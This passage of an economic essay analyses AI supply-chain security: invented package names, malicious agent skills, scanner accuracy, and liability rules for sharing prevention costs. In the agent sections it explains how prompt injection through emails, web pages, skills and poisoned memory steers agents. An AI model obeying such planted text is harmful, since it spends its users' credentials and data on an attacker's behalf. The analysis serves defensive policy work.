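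In a second case, an invented name spread unplanned. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces "react-codeshift", a blend of two real package names, to a batch of AI-written agent skills from October 2025. By January 2026, 237 code repositories contained the instruction to run it, nearly all of them copies of the first. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package, and nobody was harmed. After an initial burst from automated scanners, the package received one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skill.

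That traffic is small compared with what ordinary mistakes produce. In the *npx Confusion* research, Eriksen and colleagues registered 128 package names that appeared in commands in documentation and code but that nobody had ever published. These drew 121,539 downloads in seven months, and three of them accounted for 79% of the total. An attacker trying to maximize expected income would probably start with names like those, wherever they came from.

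PhantomRaven is the case most often reported as a real attack. In October 2025 Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages with over 86,000 downloads and said that the packages exploited names invented by AI models. It gave examples of names that a model might suggest, such as "unused-imports" for the real "eslint-plugin-unused-imports", but described no test in which a model suggested them. A person could drop the prefix by mistake too. The download figure also includes downloads by scanners. Eriksen found that scanners alone download every new release 60 to 100 times, which would account for about 7,600 to 12,600 downloads if each of the 126 packages had one release.

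Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages from the same source. They then changed their account of the campaign after its author told them it was security research, meant to show companies that they were vulnerable. The packages collected email addresses and details of people's machines without telling them, but no passwords or other secrets appear to have left those machines. Misal and Raj still object to the methods, which included rotating through more than 50 throwaway accounts.

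Secondary reports can overstate the number of known cases. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) presents the malicious package "unused-imports" as a separate real case, although Koi Security lists it among the PhantomRaven packages. The AI Incident Database includes a case in which Google's AI-written search summary recommended a malicious npm package. That package already existed and imitated a real one, so the model did not invent its name.

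None of these accounts documents a theft from someone who installed a package because a model made up its name. The one malware package in Churilov's data comes closest, but nobody has reported a victim. The lack of recorded thefts is weak evidence of safety, because a company that finds a malicious package on its machines may have no record of whether a person or a model suggested it.

### What each fix costs, and to whom

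| Who acts | Fix | Main cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its coding tool looks up each package before recommending it | One registry query per name | Names that an attacker has already registered |
| Registry | Reserve invented names, or check new ones | Regular sweeps of the models, and honest publishers turned away | Names the sweep missed |
| Deployer | Approved list, or a waiting period for new packages | Staff time and slower work | Malware that nobody notices in time |
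| User | Check each package by hand | Minutes per package | Convincing fakes |

Looking up a package name in a registry costs almost nothing. Churilov's two rounds of checks made 14,821 requests to public registry services without one server error. But Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) warn in *Package Hallucinations* that once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds and the malicious package passes as genuine. So on its own, a lookup mostly removes recommendations that would have failed harmlessly. It is still useful because it stops missing names from spreading into instructions and agent skills, where an attacker can register them months later. A lookup in October 2025 would have caught "react-codeshift" before anybody copied it.

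Providers can also make models invent fewer packages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, giving a model a list of relevant real packages along with the question cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names as the model writes them, with the aim of eliminating invented ones, but a check against the registry's own list would also accept a package that an attacker had registered. Retraining can have a much larger downside. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on correct recommendations only, which cut its invention rate from 16.1% to 2.7% but also cut the share of standard programming problems it solved from 51.4% to 25.3%. Every user of such a model would bear that loss in quality on every task, to avoid a harm that is rare so far.

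Checking packages by hand costs more than any other fix relative to the harm it prevents. Suppose a programmer spends five minutes on each package a model recommends. If 4% are invented and outsiders have registered 1% of the invented names, the programmer must check 2,500 packages on average, which takes about 208 hours, to find one that an outsider has registered. At $50 an hour that is about $10,400, and the package may turn out to be harmless. Skipping the check is reasonable unless a bad package would cost more than that. The check can also fail, since attackers can write persuasive documentation and set up a code repository that looks genuine.

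A company can check each package once for all its programmers and keep a list of the approved ones. The 2024 study calls such lists blunt and says they need constant updating. A waiting period, during which the company's tools refuse any newly created package, takes less work. If it applies only to new names, it doesn't delay security repairs, which arrive as new versions of existing packages. But the wait helps only if someone finds the malware before it ends. When Misal and Raj published their findings on 10 March 2026, 81 of the 88 packages were still on npm, and the newest had been there for 20 days, so a two-week wait would have let all 81 through.

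Raj and Sahu found an inexpensive substitute for human approval, a rule that flags a package only when it has neither a listed maintainer nor a link to its source code. The rule did as well as their trained classifier. But an attacker can get past it by supplying either detail, and the classifier tends to flag legitimate new packages for months.

A registry can protect all its users by blocking an invented name once. Blocking the 104 shared names would have covered 42% of the invented recommendations in Churilov's test, and even all 2,282 names would be a small addition to the roughly five million already on the two registries. Registries also receive every failed request for a missing package, so they could work out which names people are trying to install. They would have to keep reserving names as new models invent more, and each reservation may turn away an honest developer with a good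 use for the name. For now, outsiders do part of this work unpaid. Eriksen's firm holds 128 names, and Churilov paid for most of the sweep personally, then found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports.

Reservation also protects people whom the other fixes miss. A programmer who runs a small model at home may have no company list or provider's tool for checking names, and the model may invent package names more often than a commercial one. If the registry has blocked an invented name, the installation fails.

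## AI agents, add-on registries and hidden instructions

An invented package does harm only once somebody installs it, but an AI agent can do damage after just reading something. Suppose the dental practice sets up an agent to answer email, keep the appointment book and pay suppliers. The agent needs the practice's passwords and patient records, and it takes instructions in ordinary language. Anyone who can put text in an email or web page that the agent reads can try to give it instructions too, which is called prompt injection.

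### Cheap text and costly access

Hostile text takes the same effort to write whatever the agent can do, so the attacker's gain depends mostly on what the agent can reach. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) ran suspicious agent skills in an isolated test environment for *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*. Nearly all the attacks they confirmed used tools that write files, run commands or start other programs. Read-only tools produced almost none, although the agents used them often. The test agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so the pattern is more informative than the number of attacks.

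Suppose, using invented figures, that a hostile comment on a popular website costs $1 to write and post, 10,000 agents read it, and one in 1,000 obeys. If each obedient agent yields $20, the attacker receives $200. If developers made agents 100 times less likely to obey, the attacker would still expect to receive $2, more than the comment cost. If the agents could read the page but not pay or send anything, the attacker would receive nothing.

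The people who could prevent the loss have little reason to do so. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security firm Snyk, found that 17.7% of the skills on one large registry bring in outside content that could carry hostile text. Most of these skills are legitimate, and their developers gain users by including outside content. The website that hosts the comment loses nothing, because human readers ignore it. The loss falls on the agent's user and on people who never chose to use an agent, such as the practice's patients.

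Victims may also struggle to find out what happened. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that hostile text can enter an agent's long-term memory and take effect weeks later, during an unrelated task. By then nobody may be able to tell which page the text came from, which would leave the victim with no one to ask for compensation.

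### What a free skill brings with it

A skill gives an outsider a more dependable way to influence an agent, because the agent is supposed to follow the skill's instructions. Installing one usually means copying a folder. This grants no new privileges, but the skill's author can now direct the ones the agent already has.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills from two registries, ClawHub and SkillsMP, to estimate how much authority skills have. Half showed signs that they could run commands on the user's computer, 31% that they could send data over the network, and 13% that they could use passwords or other credentials. About one in twenty looked malicious. An AI model inferred these abilities from the skills' files, so the figures don't show how often skills used them.

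Users can see little of this before they install a skill. Authors may list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers did so, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. In at least one major agent, a skill can use the tools it lists without asking the user's permission, and unlisted tools remain available. An honest author who lists everything therefore gives users a warning that a dishonest author can omit.

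### A registry that doubled in three months

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 33,399 skills there in March and 65,175 in June, a 95% increase in 91 days. Growth then slowed, and the registry had 68,096 skills in mid-July.

If ClawHub had reviewed 100 skills a day for those 91 days, it could have covered 27% of the March catalogue but only 14% of the June one. Ordinary users weren't reviewing the rest, since 78% of the skills listed in June had neither a star nor a comment. Of the June skills with readable files, 85% contained text suggesting privileged actions such as running commands or using the network.

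A registry could prioritize reviewing the most popular tenth of skills, about 6,500, which received 47% of the 62 million downloads. But the less popular half still received about 11.7 million downloads, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate their download counts. Reviewing only popular skills would also let a malicious one spread until it became popular.

### Scanners that answer different questions

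Registries therefore rely on automated scanners. ClawHub ran three in June, and Xiong and Zhang found that, of the 61,990 skills all three had rated, at least one scanner flagged 24,148 but all three flagged only 446.

Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three scanners on a ClawHub snapshot from 31 May. VirusTotal, which checks files against many antivirus programs, flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub's final automated review called malicious. SkillSpector, which looks for excessive authority and poor disclosure, flagged 7% of those but 75% of the skills that the review called merely suspicious. One of the suspicious skills was a television remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer, which had extra control channels that its description didn't properly explain. (Koc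 and colleagues work for the organisations behind ClawHub and SkillSpector.)

The scanners also make mistakes. Two experienced reviewers in Xiong and Zhang's study judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the other two caught 25% and 22%. These rates are weighted to represent the pool of 276 skills from which the sample came. The pool contained only skills unchanged since March, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

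*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best one in use at a registry missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. ClawHub's own rule-based engine never blocked a benign skill, but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The best scanner overall, which no registry uses, missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones.

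Over a third of the false alarms came from ordinary use of passwords, keys or local settings. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending a key back to the service that had issued it. In most misses by AI-based scanners, the scanner had detected the malicious part but rated it too low or dismissed it.

Spending more on scanning did not make it more accurate. The best scanner overall cost about a tenth of a cent per skill when it ran on a small open-weight model. With GPT-5.4, the same scanner cost 51 cents per skill and wrongly flagged 31% of harmless skills.

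### Why estimates run from 0.2% to 47%

Estimates of the share of skills (add-ons for AI agents) that are malicious vary widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (February 2026) confirmed under 0.2% as malicious, while *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) cites earlier reports of up to 47%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a figure from the technology company Cisco that one campaign had planted over 800 skills, roughly a fifth of the ClawHub registry.

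| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) | Intentional abuse, confirmed by researchers | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Koc and colleagues | "Malicious" in ClawHub's automated review | 206 of 67,453 (0.3%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | Threat score above a threshold | about 5% |
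| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| *SKILLLITE*, citing Cisco | Skills planted by one campaign | roughly 20% |
| Koc and colleagues | "Suspicious" in ClawHub's automated review | 37.8% |
| *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* | Malicious behaviour or security issues | up to 47% |

Most of the range comes from different definitions. Koc and colleagues' two figures cover the same skills on the same day, and their "suspicious" label means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. Researchers can disagree even when the definition is strict. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills behind the lowest figure and judged only 95 to be malicious.

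The campaign's share of the registry depends on the date because the number of skills grew so fast. Its planted skills, 824 by a later count, were a fifth of the registry when it held about 4,000, but would have been 1.2% of the skills listed at the end of May.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found critical issues in 13.4% of all skills on ClawHub and in none of the 100 most-used skills on another registry, skills.sh. This is weak evidence about which registry is safer, because popular skills are probably better than average on any registry, and the researchers caution against the comparison. Their count of 76 is also a minimum, because they didn't have time to check every flagged skill.

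Duplicates also inflate some counts. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from one collection of 703 malicious skills, which left 193. A count of malicious skills therefore shows how often attackers publish, but is a poor guide to how many attackers there are.

### What screening costs, and who pays

Whether screening is worthwhile depends on these disputed shares. In a hypothetical example, a registry receives 1,000 new skills a day, ten of which are malicious. Each malicious skill it publishes costs users $2,000 in total. A scan costs one cent, catches 95% of malicious skills and flags 18% of legitimate ones, rates close to those of the best registry scanner in Yang and colleagues' test. A person can check a skill without error in half an hour, for $25.

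| Registry's policy | Registry pays per day | Users lose per day | Honest authors affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | $0 | $20,000 | None |
| Block whatever the scanner flags | $10 | $1,000 | 178 blocked |
| Have a person check what the scanner flags | about $4,700 | $1,000 | 178 delayed |
| Have a person check everything | $25,000 | $0 | 990 delayed |

Checking the flagged skills costs the registry and users about $5,700 together, far less than publishing everything would cost them. But the registry pays $4,700 of that, while the $19,000 benefit goes to users. A free registry earns no money by preventing a theft, though its reputation may improve.

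Blocking every flagged skill is the cheapest policy in the table only because the table omits authors' losses. About 95% of the flagged skills are honest, because honest skills are so much more common than malicious ones. If a wrongful block costs an honest author $100 in lost time, the 178 authors lose $17,800 a day, which makes the policy nearly as expensive as no screening. A registry that considers only its own costs will be tempted by the first two policies, which shift costs to users or authors.

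A scanner with fewer false alarms would help more than one that caught the few malicious skills that are still missed. With the error rates of the best scanner in the test, the registry would pay about $1,800 and users would lose $1,400, for a total of $3,200 instead of $5,700.

If only one new skill in 1,000 is malicious, which is closer to the lowest published shares, checking the flagged skills still costs about $4,500 a day because nearly all the work goes to false alarms. It prevents only $1,900 in losses, so the registry would be right to look for a cheaper method.

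Attackers can raise the registry's bill at will by submitting more skills. If publishing a skill costs five cents, 100 more malicious skills cost an attacker $5. The registry spends almost $2,400 checking them and still lets five through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found one publisher with more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern. The registry can reject exact copies automatically, but it has to repeat its checks for each variation.

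Reviewing a skill once may not be enough, even if it looks honest. Some skills fetch new instructions from a website each time they run, so their behaviour can change after the review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a Moltbook skill that checks for updates every few hours. They conclude that whoever runs Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could take over the agents of its 1.5 million users.

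Even so, as with invented package names, one check at the registry can spare many users from doing their own, since the median ClawHub skill had 515 downloads. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) proposes a common marketplace, run by a neutral party, that would apply the same checks to skills from many registries. Each service now covers only its own catalogue. Scanning skills one at a time would still miss those that are dangerous only in combination.

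### When a better agent means less deployment

A firm can also protect itself by using agents less. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on securing it (d). Three other quantities are fixed:

- θ (theta) is the AI's capability.
- μ (mu) is how well the firm's organisation is prepared to use it.
- λ (lambda) is how severe a breach would be, given the firm's controls.

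The firm's profit is:

profit = (θ + μ) × α − α² ÷ 2 − p × L − d

The first term is the benefit of using AI, and the second is the cost of reorganising work around it. The chance of a breach, p = α ÷ (α + d), rises with deployment (α) and falls with security spending (d). The loss from a breach, L = λ × α × θ, is larger for a more capable AI because Choi assumes that firms give better systems more access.

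If λ × θ is greater than 1, security spending is worthwhile. At the best level of spending, each unit of deployment costs the firm √(λθ) in expected losses and √(λθ) − 1 in security. Subtracting both from the benefit gives the most profitable deployment:

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

As θ rises, the benefit grows steadily, while the security burden grows quickly at first and then more slowly. When θ is below λ, the burden grows faster than the benefit, so the firm deploys less as AI improves. With μ = 2 and λ = 2, Choi's setting for healthcare, deployment is 1.17 at θ = 1, falls to 1.00 at θ = 2 and recovers to 1.34 at θ = 4. (These are index values, not shares of the business.) When λ is 1 or less, deployment never falls as AI improves.

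Choi then includes outsiders' losses. If outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the total expected loss is (1 + e)·p·L, but the firm counts only p·L. The best choice for society comes from the same formula with λ replaced by (1 + e) × λ. A regulator who can limit deployment but not set security spending has to set the limit lower still, because the firm will spend too little on security.

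| Sector in Choi's example | λ | e | Firm's choice | Best for society | Best if only deployment can be limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 0.3 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In this table, θ and μ are both 2. Choi scaled λ from average breach costs by industry and chose the values of e for illustration, so the table is not evidence that healthcare should avoid AI. It shows how a firm can limit its use of AI because of breach risk and still deploy more than is best for society. The financial firm deploys less than half of the 4.00 it would choose if breaches were impossible, but over three times the socially optimal amount.

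The two results depend on different assumptions. Deployment falls only if access grows with capability. If a firm gives a better agent no more access than the old one had, θ drops out of the loss and better AI always means more deployment. Choi cites a survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed, but concedes that this doesn't show access rising with capability. Where the turning point falls also depends on how the model scales benefits against losses, so it isn't a forecast for a real industry.

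The excess over what society would want arises whenever outsiders bear some of the loss and the firm ignores that part. It remains even if access stays fixed, because breaches still hurt outsiders. Choi therefore prefers rules that limit the damage, such as restricting each agent to the data its task requires, over general requirements to spend more on security. The earlier example of the hostile comment supports this preference, because limiting what agents could do removed the attacker's gain, while making them harder to fool only reduced it.

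The model leaves out several things that could change the size of either effect. Its attackers don't respond to the firm's choices, its AI doesn't help with defence, and the firm has no competitors. A firm that would rather wait may adopt a powerful agent because its rivals have, and its customers would then bear more of the risk.

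## How liability rules shift spending on prevention

The firms in Choi's model ignore the losses of outsiders. A liability rule can give firms a reason to prevent those losses by making them pay for the damage. Lawyers and economists were debating who should bear losses long before computer security became a concern.

### The cheapest precaution

*The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, argues that liability rules should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Preventing every accident would cost more than it saved. The loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to compare the price of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, so courts and officials don't have to.

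With AI systems, it is often unclear which party can prevent harm at the lowest cost. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks are best addressed in the model itself. For example, stopping agents from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable at that level than through separate safeguards built by each developer. But a model provider can't foresee risks that arise only after someone connects the model to particular tools and data. *Delegation Rights* (2026) therefore divides responsibility by the kind of failure. An agent's provider is responsible for actions beyond what the account holder authorised, the platform on which the agent acts is responsible for weak login checks, and the account holder is responsible for fraudulent instructions. This is a sensible application of Calabresi's principle, though the paper's economic model does not identify one liability rule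 as best.

The American judge Learned Hand had made a similar comparison in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was aboard. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the chance of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). An owner who takes no precautions is negligent if:

B < P × L

A negligence test should compare the cost of each extra precaution with the loss that precaution prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dental practice has a 1% chance each year of a break-in that would cost the practice and its patients $300,000, an expected loss of $3,000 a year. A second login check would cost $2,000 a year, including lost time. If the check stops half of break-ins, it prevents only $1,500 of expected loss and isn't worth buying, although the practice might seem negligent without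 it because $2,000 is less than $3,000. If it stops 80%, it prevents $2,400 and the practice ought to have it.

The formula counts the patients' losses as well as the practice's. If the practice itself would lose only $100,000, the better check saves it $800 a year, so without liability for the patients' losses it won't pay $2,000 for the check.

### Negligence, strict liability and regulation

In work from the 1980s that lawyers still use, the economist Steven Shavell compared three ways of getting companies to take precautions. Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take due care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under regulation, officials require a precaution in advance and can punish a company that lacks it, even if no harm has occurred.

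Negligence, strict liability and regulation all lead companies to take the same care if everyone is well informed and companies can pay for the harm they cause. The rules differ in what courts and regulators need to know. A court that applies negligence has to know what a precaution costs and how well it works, and a regulator has to know this before any accident. Under strict liability, the court needs to establish only the harm and its cause, and the company works out which precautions are worth their cost.

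Negligence and strict liability also differ in who bears the harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. Under negligence, the victims bear it. A company that sells AI agents with reasonable safeguards therefore has no reason to consider whether it is selling too many, because it doesn't pay for the remaining hijackings. Strict liability gives it a reason by making it pay for them. But victims who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful.

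In a 1984 article, Shavell compared the advantages of liability and regulation. Liability makes use of what companies know about their own risks, which is usually more than officials know, and it is cheaper to run because courts have to act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause or victims would probably never sue. Both conditions are common in computer security.

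### What a firm spends on its own account

How much would a firm spend on security if no rule made it care about anyone else? Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm that is protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Without extra security, an attack succeeds with probability v. If the firm spends z, the probability falls to S, and each further dollar lowers it by less than the last. The firm chooses z to maximise:

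(v − S) × L − z

L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack, so v × L is the expected loss without extra security. S is the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm spends z on security. For two broad families of S, the most profitable z is at most about 37% (1/e) of that expected loss, and usually much less.

An example from one of these families shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the expected loss is 100 without protection, and every 37 spent cuts the chance of a breach to 37% of its previous level. The firm spends 37, which leaves an expected loss of 37. Spending another 37 would reduce that loss by only 23. If 10 bought the same effect as 37, the firm would buy more protection but spend only 23 in total. If the same effect cost 90, it would spend about 9, because hardly any protection would be worth its price.

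A firm shouldn't always start with its weakest system. Gordon and Loeb found that extremely vulnerable information can be so expensive to protect that the money does more good on moderately vulnerable systems. A hospital with a scheduling system from 2009 may be in this position.

The 37% limit depends on the model's assumptions. The firm is risk-neutral, makes a one-time decision, and faces a single threat whose likelihood it can't affect. No loss is catastrophic, and even small amounts of spending reduce the expected loss a little. The last assumption matters because a single measure that cost 90 and removed an expected loss of 100 would be worth buying but would exceed the limit. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) discusses research that extended the 37% rule and research that found exceptions to it.

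The firm in the model also counts only its own losses. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added losses to outsiders and found that these raise the best level of spending by at most 37% of the outsiders' expected loss. If outsiders in the example would lose 300 on top of the firm's 100, the best spending for everyone combined is about 88. The firm still spends 37, so spending and remaining losses total 184, compared with 125 at the best level. A rule that made the firm pay the outsiders' losses would lead it to spend about 88.

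### When several parties guard one system

Several parties usually protect a piece of software, and what each should do depends on what the others do. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses the two cases from Anderson and Moore's medieval city, in which safety depends on either the sum of everyone's efforts or the least careful party. If several people can publish new versions of a package, its safety depends on the least careful of them, because an attacker needs only one of their passwords. Varian also analyses a case in which safety depends only on the most careful party, as when one good scanner at a registry removes a malicious skill for everybody.

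When security depends on the parties' combined effort, the party that gains most from each dollar of care does all the work, and the others rely on it. That party may not be the one that can provide care most cheaply. Suppose a failure would cost a registry 10 and a deployer 90, and a unit of care costs the registry 1 and the deployer 3. The deployer gains 30 for each dollar of care and the registry only 10, so the deployer provides all the care, at three times what it would cost the registry. It also provides too little, because it ignores the registry's loss. The same happens when only the best effort counts. When the least careful party sets the level of security, nobody does more than the party that gains least per dollar, since extra care would be wasted.

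If security depends on the sum of both parties' efforts, making the registry pay for the deployer's loss leads each to take the right amount of care. The registry now faces the whole loss of 100, so it does as much as it should. The deployer is sure of compensation and does nothing, which is also what it should do. This is Calabresi's rule, which Varian, following Shavell, notes is correct only in rather special circumstances, including this one.

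The rule fails when security depends on the least careful party, because both parties must then take care, and one that expects full compensation has no reason to. Varian shows that a negligence standard works in this case. A court sets a level of due care, and anyone who falls below it pays the others' losses. The standard also helps the parties coordinate, since without it both may stay careless because neither gains by improving alone. A correctly set standard works in the other cases too, but the court has to know the correct level.

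### One loss, four parties

Suppose attacks through an AI coding tool cause an expected loss of 100, and four parties can each take one precaution. All the figures are invented. The model provider can prevent 80% of the loss at a cost of 5, the registry 60% for 10, the deployer 70% for 30 and the user 50% for 60. Each precaution prevents its percentage of whatever loss the others leave, so the loss falls to 20 if the provider acts and to 8 if the registry acts too.

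| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| User | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Deployer | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Registry | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Provider | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Provider and registry | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Provider, registry and deployer | 45 | 2.4 | 47.4 |
| All four | 105 | 1.2 | 106.2 |

If users bear the loss, nobody takes precautions. A user would have to spend 60 to save 50, and the other three parties have nothing to lose. The total cost stays at 100, even though a precaution costing 5 would remove most of it. If the provider bears the loss instead, it takes precautions and the total cost drops to 25.

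The provider can do better by paying the registry to take its precaution. Once the provider has acted, that precaution would cost the registry 10 and save the provider another 12. Any payment between 10 and 12 leaves both better off and brings the total to 23. The deal works only if the provider can check that the registry takes the precaution, and if negotiating and enforcing it costs less than 2.

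Such a deal is harder to reach when the provider has competitors. Suppose five identical providers each bear a fifth of the loss. The registry's precaution now saves each of them 2.4. Four of them together would save only 9.6, which is less than the 10 the precaution costs, so all five have to contribute, and each would rather let the others pay.

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that if bargaining were free, it wouldn't matter who first bore the loss. Even if the users bore it, they would pay the provider 5 and the registry 10, and the total would be 23. But 2,000 dental practices can't each negotiate with a model provider, so they accept its standard terms. The terms that Treude examined leave customers responsible for the code. Liability rules therefore matter most between parties who can't bargain.

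A negligence rule can reach the total cost of 23 without any contract. If courts apply Hand's formula to each party, assuming that the others take due care, the provider must spend 5 to save 32, and the registry must spend 10 to save 12. The deployer need not spend 30 to save 5.6. The users bear the remaining loss of 8. The courts would need good figures, however, since underestimating the registry's saving by 20% would excuse it from acting. A regulator who ordered all four to act as a precaution would bring the total to 106.2, which is worse than doing nothing.

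Dividing the loss between the provider and the registry works badly. If each bears half, the provider still acts, but the registry won't spend 10 on a precaution that saves it only 6. The registry would act only if it bore at least 83.3% of the loss, and the provider would stop if the registry's share rose above 84.4%. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about strict liability divided according to each party's carelessness. It finds that parties may rely on one another's care or engage in rent-seeking, which here would mean taking precautions mainly to shift liability to others.

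Moving the loss from users to the provider saves 75 in this example, while perfecting the arrangement saves only another 2. The larger saving depends on the provider being the cheapest cost avoider. If its precaution prevented 10% of the loss instead of 80%, the total cost would be 95 with the provider liable and 50 with the registry liable. The choice of party therefore depends on evidence about how well each precaution works. With invented packages, for example, a provider's lookup misses any name that an attacker has already registered, while a registry can block the name for everyone.

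### Defendants without money, harm without a trail

These totals assume that the liable party can pay. Suppose the expected loss of 100 is a one in 100 chance of losing 10,000, and the loss falls on a registry whose small foundation owns 500. The foundation can't lose more than that, so its expected bill is 5. The registry's precaution costs 10 and would cut the expected bill by 3, so the registry won't take it unless it has at least 1,667 to lose.

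*Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk providers of agents may have to hold insurance or post a bond before certification. A bond puts the provider's own money at stake, but volunteers who maintain a software package could hardly afford one. Insurance pays the victims, but it encourages care only if the insurer checks its customers' precautions and charges careless ones more. Otherwise, a provider pays the same premium whether or not it takes precautions.

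Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Shavell's framework to the companies that build and run AI systems and conclude that a party not exposed to losses invests too little in prevention. This is true only when the party's care is worth its cost. In the table, the deployer and the user should spend nothing once the other two have acted.

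Victims also have to find out who harmed them. If they can trace only a fraction of cases, the liable party expects to pay only that fraction of the loss. How much this matters depends on the price of care:

| Liable party, acting alone | Cost of care | Loss prevented | Share of cases victims must trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 5 | 80 | 6% |
| Registry | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| Deployer | 30 | 70 | 43% |

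A very cheap precaution remains worthwhile for a company even when victims seldom trace the harm to its source. One standard remedy for untraced harm is to multiply the damages, so that a company caught in one case out of ten pays ten times the loss. But the multiplied damages may exceed the company's assets, which again leaves a defendant that can't pay.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) explains why harm caused by AI is hard to trace to a responsible company. One company may supply the training data, another train the model, a third adjust it and a fourth deploy it, and evidence about which choice caused the harm may lie inside a model that outsiders can't examine. Hilbert proposes that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have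 reduced the risk. This shifts the burden of proof to the company, which holds the evidence. A victim still has to know which system was involved, though, and a patient whose records leaked might be able to name the dental practice but not the AI agent.

Hilbert also points to pooled funds. In the United States, a tax on every dose of vaccine pays for a fund that compensates people with injuries. About 60% of its awards are settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine was the cause. A similar fund for AI could pay victims who would lose in court. But if careless companies paid the same charge as careful ones, the fund wouldn't encourage prevention. Hilbert therefore sees such funds as an addition to liability based on fault.

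### Careless victims and blamed users

In the table, the user's precaution was too expensive to be worth taking. Suppose a new login tool lets users halve the loss for 1 instead of 60. The best arrangement is now for the provider and user to act, for a total of 16, and the registry's precaution is no longer worth its cost. But if the provider compensates users for all their losses, they won't use the tool, and the total stays at 25, or 23 if the provider pays the registry.

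The usual solution is a legal defence that lets the provider refuse to compensate users who did not adopt the cheap tool. Users would then adopt it, because going without it would save them 1 but risk a loss of 20. This kind of defence can work badly if companies can invoke it too easily, as British banks could with disputed withdrawals.

In many American cases a jury decides whose fault an accident was, and people sometimes blame the AI system, which can't be sued or pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that blame goes. They gave each of 199 Americans two of four stories in which an AI system contributed to an accidental harm, such as leaking an author's manuscript or deleting a company's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the AI user (the person who instructed the system) and the AI system. After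 learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

About 36% of the participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. Of the 97 answers that did so, 71 (73%) later moved some of the AI's share to people other than the deployer. The blame went to the AI user in 31 answers, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. Part of this shift occurs because the remaining shares have to grow to add up to 100%. After allowing for that, the victim or the user still took on extra blame in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

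One participant first gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. With the AI system excluded, the participant gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%. The deployer's share fell, whereas it would have risen to 55% if the deployer had inherited the AI system's share. If the loss is $100,000, each party pays only its own share, and the user has no money, the victim collects $30,000 instead of $55,000.

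This also weakens the deployer's incentive to prevent losses. In the earlier example, a deployer acting alone could spend 30 to prevent a loss of 70. It will do so if it expects to bear 55% of losses, since that saves it 38.5, but not if it expects to bear 30%, since that saves it only 21.

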